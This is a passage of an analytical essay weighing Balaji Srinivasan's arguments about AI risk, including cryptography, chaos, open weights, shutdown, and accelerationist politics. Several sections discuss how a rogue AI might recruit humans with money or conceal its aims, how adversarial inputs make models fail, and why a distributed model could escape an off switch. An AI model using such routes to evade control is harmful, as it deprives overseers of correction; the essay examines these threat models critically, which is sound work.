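If robots are scarce, an AI would have to work through people, and Srinivasan thinks people are hard to direct. He starts from the principal-agent problem, which is that someone you hire has interests that may conflict with yours. A boss and one employee can each win or lose, which gives four possible outcomes. With n people there are 2^n outcomes, which is 1,024 for ten people and a 302-digit number for a thousand. In many of those outcomes, one group gains at another's expense, and somebody has a reason to defect.

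Start-ups give employees shares so that everybody does best when the company succeeds. Srinivasan says a drone is like a hand, which doesn't need shares because it has no interests apart from its owner's. An AI could therefore command a thousand drones directly, but to command a thousand people it would have to keep them satisfied.

The arithmetic is right, but the number of outcomes is a poor measure of how hard it is to coordinate people. An employer with a thousand staff bargains with each worker separately, and each mostly considers whether the wage is worth the work, so the employer doesn't have to search through all the combinations. Ordinary companies coordinate many thousands of people this way, including plenty who own no shares.

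Srinivasan calls Bitcoin the closest thing we have to a system that nobody can turn off, and says it exists only because millions of humans keep it going. Many of them do so because they earn money from it or own some, and none of them needs to know who designed it. An AI with money could perhaps recruit people to maintain it on similar terms.

He is more persuasive about an AI that asks people to do something plainly against their own interests. Many would refuse, and some would call the police. But they would have to know what the work was for, and a person who rents out a server or delivers a parcel usually can't tell.

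### What mathematics rules out

Srinivasan argued to Labenz that chaos rules out the machine in some stories about superintelligence, which thinks for the equivalent of a million years and then makes one perfect move. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences at the start soon become enormous. He made the argument in words, but it is easy to put in numbers.

Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is off by a small amount δ₀. In a chaotic system the error after time t is roughly

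δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ says how fast errors grow. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, it lasts for a time

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides δ₀ by 1,000, which adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to T. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, so a thousandfold improvement adds ten days and a millionfold improvement adds only twenty. More intelligence won't help much either, because the limit comes from measurement rather than reasoning.

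So a machine cannot work out one perfect move in a chaotic world, but it does not need a long forecast if it can keep observing. If it measures the system every hour, the error has only an hour to grow before the next correction, and the machine can often keep the system near its target indefinitely. Sailors can likewise cross an ocean without knowing next month's weather. Srinivasan partly concedes this when he says that one has to "react to them in real time", and a fast machine might be good at that. Humans face the same limit on forecasting, so chaos gives them no particular advantage.

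His other mathematical barrier is cryptography. An AI can fake a photograph, but it can't fake a digital signature without the private key, which is a secret number. He expects keys to protect robots as well as money, and credits cryptocurrency with getting hundreds of millions of people to keep a key safe, since they lose their money if they don't. In 2023 he added the caveat that some of this would fail if somebody proved that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The caveat is missing from *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, where he wrote that AI "(provably) can't solve chaotic, turbulent, or cryptographic equations" and that crypto "is roughly what AI can't do".

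"Provably" is wrong, because the security of the codes in everyday use rests on the unproven assumption that certain problems are hard. Mathematicians believe this because many clever people have failed to solve them. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, and even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that the particular problems behind today's codes are hard.

The assumption has already failed in places. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there, in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards adopted by the American standards agency NIST. Even so, both companies now plan to replace their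 own systems in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now. PYMNTS's *Crypto’s AI Security Threat Could Hit Prices Before It Hits Wallets* (2026) describes cryptocurrency executives rushing to protect their assets.

This is a long way from an AI forging Bitcoin payments, and Srinivasan said in 2023 that defenders should use AI to attack their own cryptography and fix what it finds. The two companies did the first part, and there are new standards to move to. But AI has now done some of what he said it provably couldn't, and the new standards also rest on unproved assumptions. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that Anthropic separately found a theoretical method that might one day help to crack encryption. The method concerns lattices, the mathematics behind several of the post-quantum standards.

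Strong cryptography also keeps out only those who don't have the key, and a company that puts an AI agent in charge of its warehouse robots will have to give the agent that key.

### Many gods

Srinivasan thinks the usual fear of AI borrows from the Bible. It replaces a vengeful god who turns sinners into pillars of salt with a vengeful AI that turns everyone into paperclips, as in a well-known thought experiment about a machine with a badly chosen goal. He prefers a "polytheistic" picture closer to Hinduism or ancient Greece, with many AI systems of similar strength, each serving its own community. He imagined an AI Jesus and an AI Lee Kuan Yew, named after Singapore's first prime minister, with engineers tending them as priests tend a temple. There might be a "war of the gods", but no single god would rule. "If everybody has 1, then nobody has an advantage on it," he told Labenz.

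In 2025 Srinivasan said that many factions had built models of similar ability and that nobody had a huge lead, as he had forecast in 2023. He also thought AI was spreading power, because there were so many AI companies, small teams could do more, and good open models were on the way.

He has been largely right about this. In November 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Open models are also cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in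 September the best of them trailed the closed leader by three points on another index, at 60 per cent of the price. Srinivasan says both that AI is expensive to run and that competition is fierce, but competition lowers the price, which weakens expense as a constraint on AI.

These comparisons cover models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were unreleased. But two rival companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, as Srinivasan would predict.

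He may be less right about where power is heading. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that AI is moving in the opposite direction from the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and spread to more people. Greater intelligence has come from more computing power, data and electricity, so AI systems are growing and moving into larger data centres. Power can still spread to small groups that use AI while it concentrates among those who train it. A team of three can do a lot with a downloaded model, but it depends on someone with an enormous budget to keep training models and giving them away.

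Even if the balance lasts, it may not protect anybody. Rough equality keeps the peace when each side can defend itself or credibly threaten to retaliate. It wouldn't help with Labenz's home pathogen kits, because one careless owner could start an outbreak, and Srinivasan never explained why AI would be different. Several AIs could also displace people as thoroughly as one, since companies would be competing with each other to replace their workers.

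### Open weights and the off switch

Srinivasan had a second reason to want open weights, besides the balance of power. Researchers at FAR AI, a safety group, had beaten a superhuman Go program with an odd strategy that any good human player would have seen through. Labenz said such tricks are easier to find when you can examine a model's weights. Srinivasan conjectured from this that "open weights means safety", because anyone with the weights could work out an input that makes the model fail. He compared these inputs to magic words that make a monster power down.

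He called it a conjecture and said his intuition was that engineers could probably make models more robust, in which case the magic words would stop working. While they do work, anyone can use them, so someone who can make a hostile model fail can also make a useful one misbehave. Labenz saw the same fragility as a bad sign, because developers had spent years trying to stop models from saying certain things, and a few well-chosen words could still make models say them.

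The technology industry made a different case for open weights in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter dated 24 July. Its signatories argue that open models lower costs, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and give cyber defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They add that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They admit that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". According to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026), 25 companies signed at first. Microsoft later counted more than 270, including Srinivasan's former employers Andreessen Horowitz and Coinbase.

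The letter's signatories say that openness makes AI safer because a large community can find a model's weaknesses and repair them. This is nearly the opposite of Srinivasan's argument, since his magic words work only if the weaknesses remain.

Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not, which added to the suspicions behind the August dispute over its motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Amodei accepted the points about access and competition but rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders. He asked for tighter controls on chips going to authoritarian governments, a crackdown on the large-scale copying of models by training on their outputs, and compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In his statement for Anthropic, he called open models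 without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to do when an open model is dangerous.

Srinivasan's last line of defence is to shut a rogue AI down. "There's almost nothing living that we haven't been able to kill," he told Labenz. He argues that the program would have to run on somebody's chips, and that most of the world's devices use a handful of operating systems. Apple, Google or Microsoft could wipe it out by sending an update to a billion machines, and a few executives could arrange this between them.

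Anthropic's same-day shutdown of two models in June 2026 suggests that this is quite plausible for a closed model, if somebody notices the problem in time. But such a switch depends on central control, which Srinivasan wants to break up. He hopes powerful models will run on servers in many countries, under owners who "do not bow to DC or Beijing". Those owners could refuse the update, and Moonshot, which made Kimi K3.1 Pro, cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

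## Whom does he call "decels", and how close is he to the accelerationists?

Srinivasan worries more about people restricting AI out of fear than about AI harming people. In the 2023 interview with Cognitive Revolution, he blamed "decels" and "degrowthers" for stopping progress in nuclear power. A Studio Dirt article on the labels technologists give each other lists decels separately from "safetycels", who want safety to come first. Both words are insults that echo "incel", a name for men who resent having no sexual partners.

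Srinivasan mostly ignores the difference between the two groups. His map of future politics has a single axis, which he says he tweeted about years before the current arguments over AI. At one end is "Uncle Ted", who stands for degrowth and deceleration. This is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against industrial society. At the other end is "Uncle Fred", the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who stands for self-improvement and expansion to the stars. Srinivasan expects both left and right to split along this axis. He thinks some on the left will object that technology weakens the state and some on the right that it offends God, while libertarians on both sides will defend it.

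Srinivasan would let anyone who wants to live in the woods do so, but he thinks even a hundred people would soon strip the trees bare, because humans now depend on their tools. This is a good argument against Kaczynski, but few people who want to regulate AI agree with him. Labenz, the interviewer, called himself a "techno optimist libertarian on just about every issue" and hoped AI would give everyone medical advice for pennies a visit. Labenz belongs near Uncle Fred on almost everything, but he still thought AI might need special caution.

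Srinivasan's second description of his opponents fits them better. He asks whether a person considers God, the state or encryption the most powerful force in the world. People who worry about AI safety, he said, are often atheists who have replaced "GOD with GOV" and are praying to a government that lost its strength long ago. That describes somebody who asks Congress for a new regulator, but such a person is nearly the opposite of Kaczynski, who wanted to bring down the whole system, including the government.

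He made his harshest remark while describing people who might kill on an AI's instructions. He compared them to Al-Qaeda and said "the pause AI people" were one step away from that. He cited no act or threat. PauseAI, the best-known group campaigning for a halt, publicly rules out violence. Believing that everyone is about to die could still push an unstable person to violence, but many causes carry that risk. The comparison is also odd because the terrorists he had in mind worship and obey a machine that the campaigners want nobody to build.

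### Three Americas and three world powers

Srinivasan divides the United States into three parts. Blue America is the Democratic-leaning world of government, journalism, law and medicine. Red America is conservative and lost many of its factories to China. He thinks "gray" or technological America is the only part that can still compete globally. He estimates that about half its people are immigrants and that most of its customers live abroad. In 2023 he saw red America beginning to ally with gray America.

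He attributes blue America's hostility to AI to the kinds of jobs people there hold. Programmers need no licence, so they took up AI coding tools at once. A union protects screenwriters, and licensing protects doctors and lawyers. AI threatens all three groups because someone in India or the Midwest with an Android phone can now do part of their work for much less money. He compared them to factory workers whose jobs had gone to China and expected them to demand protection too. Hollywood's writers had won contractual limits on AI that autumn, after a long strike.

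He also divides the world into three powers, named NYT, CCP and BTC after the New York Times, the Chinese Communist Party and Bitcoin. They stand for American technology under American rules, Chinese technology under the party's rules, and a global industry bound by neither. In his view, China's advantage is data, because the party can make the whole population contribute it and can pay people in digital currency to clean it up. The third group has money. He calculated that if Bitcoin reached a few hundred thousand dollars, between a third and a half of the world's billionaires would owe their wealth to cryptocurrency.

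So far the third power has done little in AI. People can download a strong model of their own, as he hoped, but by Raschka's comparison the best of these at the end of 2026 came from Moonshot in China and Amazon in the United States, companies that belong to the first two powers.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its announcement to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs the hardware company Extropic. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, Verdon says the movement began when he and a few others, including an anonymous user called bayeslord, bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries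 to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter supplied with outside energy can settle into arrangements that capture more of it. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successively better ways of capturing it, and say that people who speed these up are following the "will of the universe".

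The physics doesn't support that much. The theorems behind England's work compare a process with the same process run backwards. The odds of a process reversing do fall exponentially as it dissipates more energy, but this does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they use, and a likely future need not be a good one. A reader made the second point in a comment below the notes, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her nutrients should return to the ecosystem.

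Verdon and bayeslord make a better argument against regulation, using a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. To apply it to a market, suppose that technology i has a share pᵢ and grows at a rate rᵢ, so that the average growth rate is r̄ = Σ pᵢrᵢ. Technologies that grow faster than average gain share:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

If the individual growth rates stay fixed, the average rises at the rate

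dr̄/dt = Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)rᵢ = Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)²

which is the variance of the growth rates. If every technology grows equally fast, the variance is zero and nothing improves. Regulators who make everybody do the same thing therefore slow progress. Beff and bayeslord add that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe.

In this model, a bad technology only loses market share. The equations don't include a technology that wrecks the market for everyone, which is what people who fear AI have in mind. The model also measures only growth, so a very addictive product would count as a success.

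Srinivasan also appeals to chaos, but to argue that a superintelligence could not foresee everything. The e/acc notes use the argument against governments, which can likewise observe and correct as they go.

Srinivasan and e/acc differ more over humanity's future. E/acc has no special allegiance to biological life, according to its notes, and Verdon, who calls himself a post-humanist, thinks intelligence must move into other materials to spread to the stars. Srinivasan puts transhumanism, the improvement of humans through technology, at Uncle Fred's end of his axis. The e/acc notes describe a strict focus on transhumanism as "awfully anthropocentric".

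### Andreessen's manifesto and Buterin's reply

Marc Andreessen, Horowitz's partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023. Andreessen (2023) argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that free markets are the best way to organise it. He endorses accelerationism, which he defines as deliberately propelling technological development. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that letting people die because somebody prevented the AI that would have saved them "is a form of murder".

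That conclusion depends on how dangerous AI is. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if it cut at least 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion) from the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. Someone who thinks there is no risk should agree with Andreessen, but someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent, and thinks a year's extra work would remove a tenth of it, should want the delay.

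Andreessen lists "existential risk" with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as names for a campaign to demoralise society, and doesn't argue about how large the risk is. He writes that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, including deceleration, central planning, monopolies and the precautionary principle. He says the precautionary principle would have stopped nearly all progress since people first used fire. But he then attributes his opponents' views to "resentment, bitterness, and rage", which is hard to read as a comment on ideas alone.

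A more sympathetic critic, Vitalik Buterin, answered him six weeks later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it by even a decade would do great harm. He points to life expectancy, which rose so much over the past century that both world wars are only dips in the chart. But he argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. He says some inventions reliably make the world better and some protect people from other inventions, and the pursuit of profit alone won't lead people to develop them. He sketches the accelerationist view as danger behind and utopia ahead, while his own sketch keeps the danger behind but shows several paths forward, some of them bad.

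Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the d can mean defensive, decentralised or differential. It means putting more effort into technologies that protect people, such as cryptography. He also treats AI as fundamentally different from other technologies and deserving of unusual care.

The manifesto has no good answer to this. A person can accept everything Andreessen writes about growth and still want vaccines to arrive before home pathogen kits. Buterin's approach is also difficult, because somebody has to decide which technologies are defensive, and many can be used for both attack and defense. For example, AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Srinivasan partly agrees with Buterin, since he expects cryptography to protect people against AI fakes. In a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2026), an April podcast, he discussed cryptography as a way to rebuild trust online.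 But he doesn't share Buterin's view that AI needs unusual care.

### What ties Srinivasan to them

Srinivasan's connection with Andreessen is well documented. Andreessen's firm, a16z, listed him as a general partner in May 2014, when it published Summers and Srinivasan's *The Two Big Problems With Thomas Piketty's "Capital in the Twenty-First Century"* (2014), a conversation with a former US Treasury secretary. Andreessen later praised his "output per minute of good new ideas" in a blurb for *The Network State*. In 2023 Srinivasan told Labenz that he was writing a long piece on the limits of AI with two partners at the firm, Martin Casado and "Vijay", evidently Vijay Pande. Casado also took part in a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025), a podcast of 28 July 2025 about AI and the metaphors people use for it.

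Four days later the firm posted another conversation, Srinivasan and Torenberg's *Balaji on How Tech Truly Wins Media* (2025). It appeared under "American Dynamism", the firm's label for its work in the American national interest, which is odd because Srinivasan expects the country to decline. But appearing on one of these podcasts is weak evidence of agreement, since a16z crypto, the firm's cryptocurrency arm, also hosted Buterin and Verdon to debate whether anyone should slow AI down.

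His ties to e/acc are weaker. In a side note, Verdon and bayeslord wrote that his network states excited them, because an archipelago of small states competing for members would let good forms of government evolve. Srinivasan told Labenz that e/acc sits on the boundary between American and decentralised technology. He sounds like an observer of a neighbouring movement there, and neither text describes him as a member. Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that begins with Beff Jezos and bayeslord and does not include Srinivasan. Srinivasan has used the word "techno-optimism" for himself, most recently when he promised Kazakhstan a haven for it.

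The three differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests:

| | Srinivasan | e/acc | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Wants people to leave and found new ones | Prefers competition to control from above | Opposes central planning but accepts welfare and defence spending |
| The nation | Expects American decline and backs a global industry | Puts civilisation as a whole first | Wants America and its allies to be strong |
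| Open models | Wants them to spread, with no limits on computing | Verdon argues that they need no regulation | Leaves them out of the manifesto, though his firm signed the 2026 letter supporting them |
| Catastrophic risk | Thinks loss of control possible but distant | Dismisses "AGI alarmists" and welcomes non-biological successors | Treats talk of it as demoralising |

Verdon's view of open models comes from Reason's interview *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). The idea of a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the American right to bear arms, also came up in the interview.

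Srinivasan's disagreement with Andreessen about the nation has the largest practical consequences. Srinivasan expects technology to split into an American branch, whose members build weapons and want to ban TikTok, and an internet branch for the 80 per cent of humanity who live in neither the United States nor China. Andreessen's manifesto belongs with the American branch. He needs a working government in Washington, if only to defend the country, whereas Srinivasan is planning for that government not to work.

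### Do technologists and institutions line up as he says?

In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, which found that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought so. Only 8 per cent said AI was developing too slowly. These results fit poorly with Srinivasan's 2023 map, which showed red America joining the technologists. The alliance did form at the top, where investors such as David Sacks went to work for Trump, but it doesn't seem to have won over Republican voters on this question.

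Licensed professionals don't dominate the opposition either. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, describes a coalition of trade unions, environmental groups opposed to data centres, conservatives who dislike AI companions, and people who don't want Washington to override state laws. Sun said in Bankless' *AI populism warning shots before 2028* that groups from different sides of politics were coming together to protest.

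Srinivasan seems to have noticed this. In an interview quoted in *Neither Left nor Right but Tech*, he said that technologists stood to the capitalist right of the Democrats but might soon stand to the "internationalist left" of the Republicans. In *2028*, a hostile blog post, Turner reports that Srinivasan has since warned his peers that red and blue America might unite against them. The July 2025 podcast also had a segment on a coming backlash against AI. This later forecast matches the poll much better than the earlier one did.

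The technologists are divided too. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Nobody has proved that there was an agreement, but the leaders had made their statements openly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the companies could discuss safety.

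Srinivasan could reply that these people were never on his side. In 2023 he called OpenAI and DeepMind "Blue AI" and said that many AI researchers stayed loyal to Washington partly because they lived in San Francisco. He thought Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, might become "Red AI". But SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, is one of the four companies in the lawsuit. If every technologist who supports a slowdown counts as blue, the claim that technologists oppose one can't be proved wrong or used to predict what any of them will do.

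Labenz had objected to this way of thinking, saying AI was so unlike anything before it that people should examine it directly, without first asking which side it helps. Srinivasan answered that the tribal view has to come first, because a person's tribe decides which laws bind them and whose armed officials enforce them.

He is right that anyone designing a rule has to know who will obey it. But Labenz was asking how dangerous AI is, and that doesn't depend on who enforces the rules. If the danger is real and crosses borders, the limits of enforcement are a reason to seek agreement with rival governments, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963 when they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.
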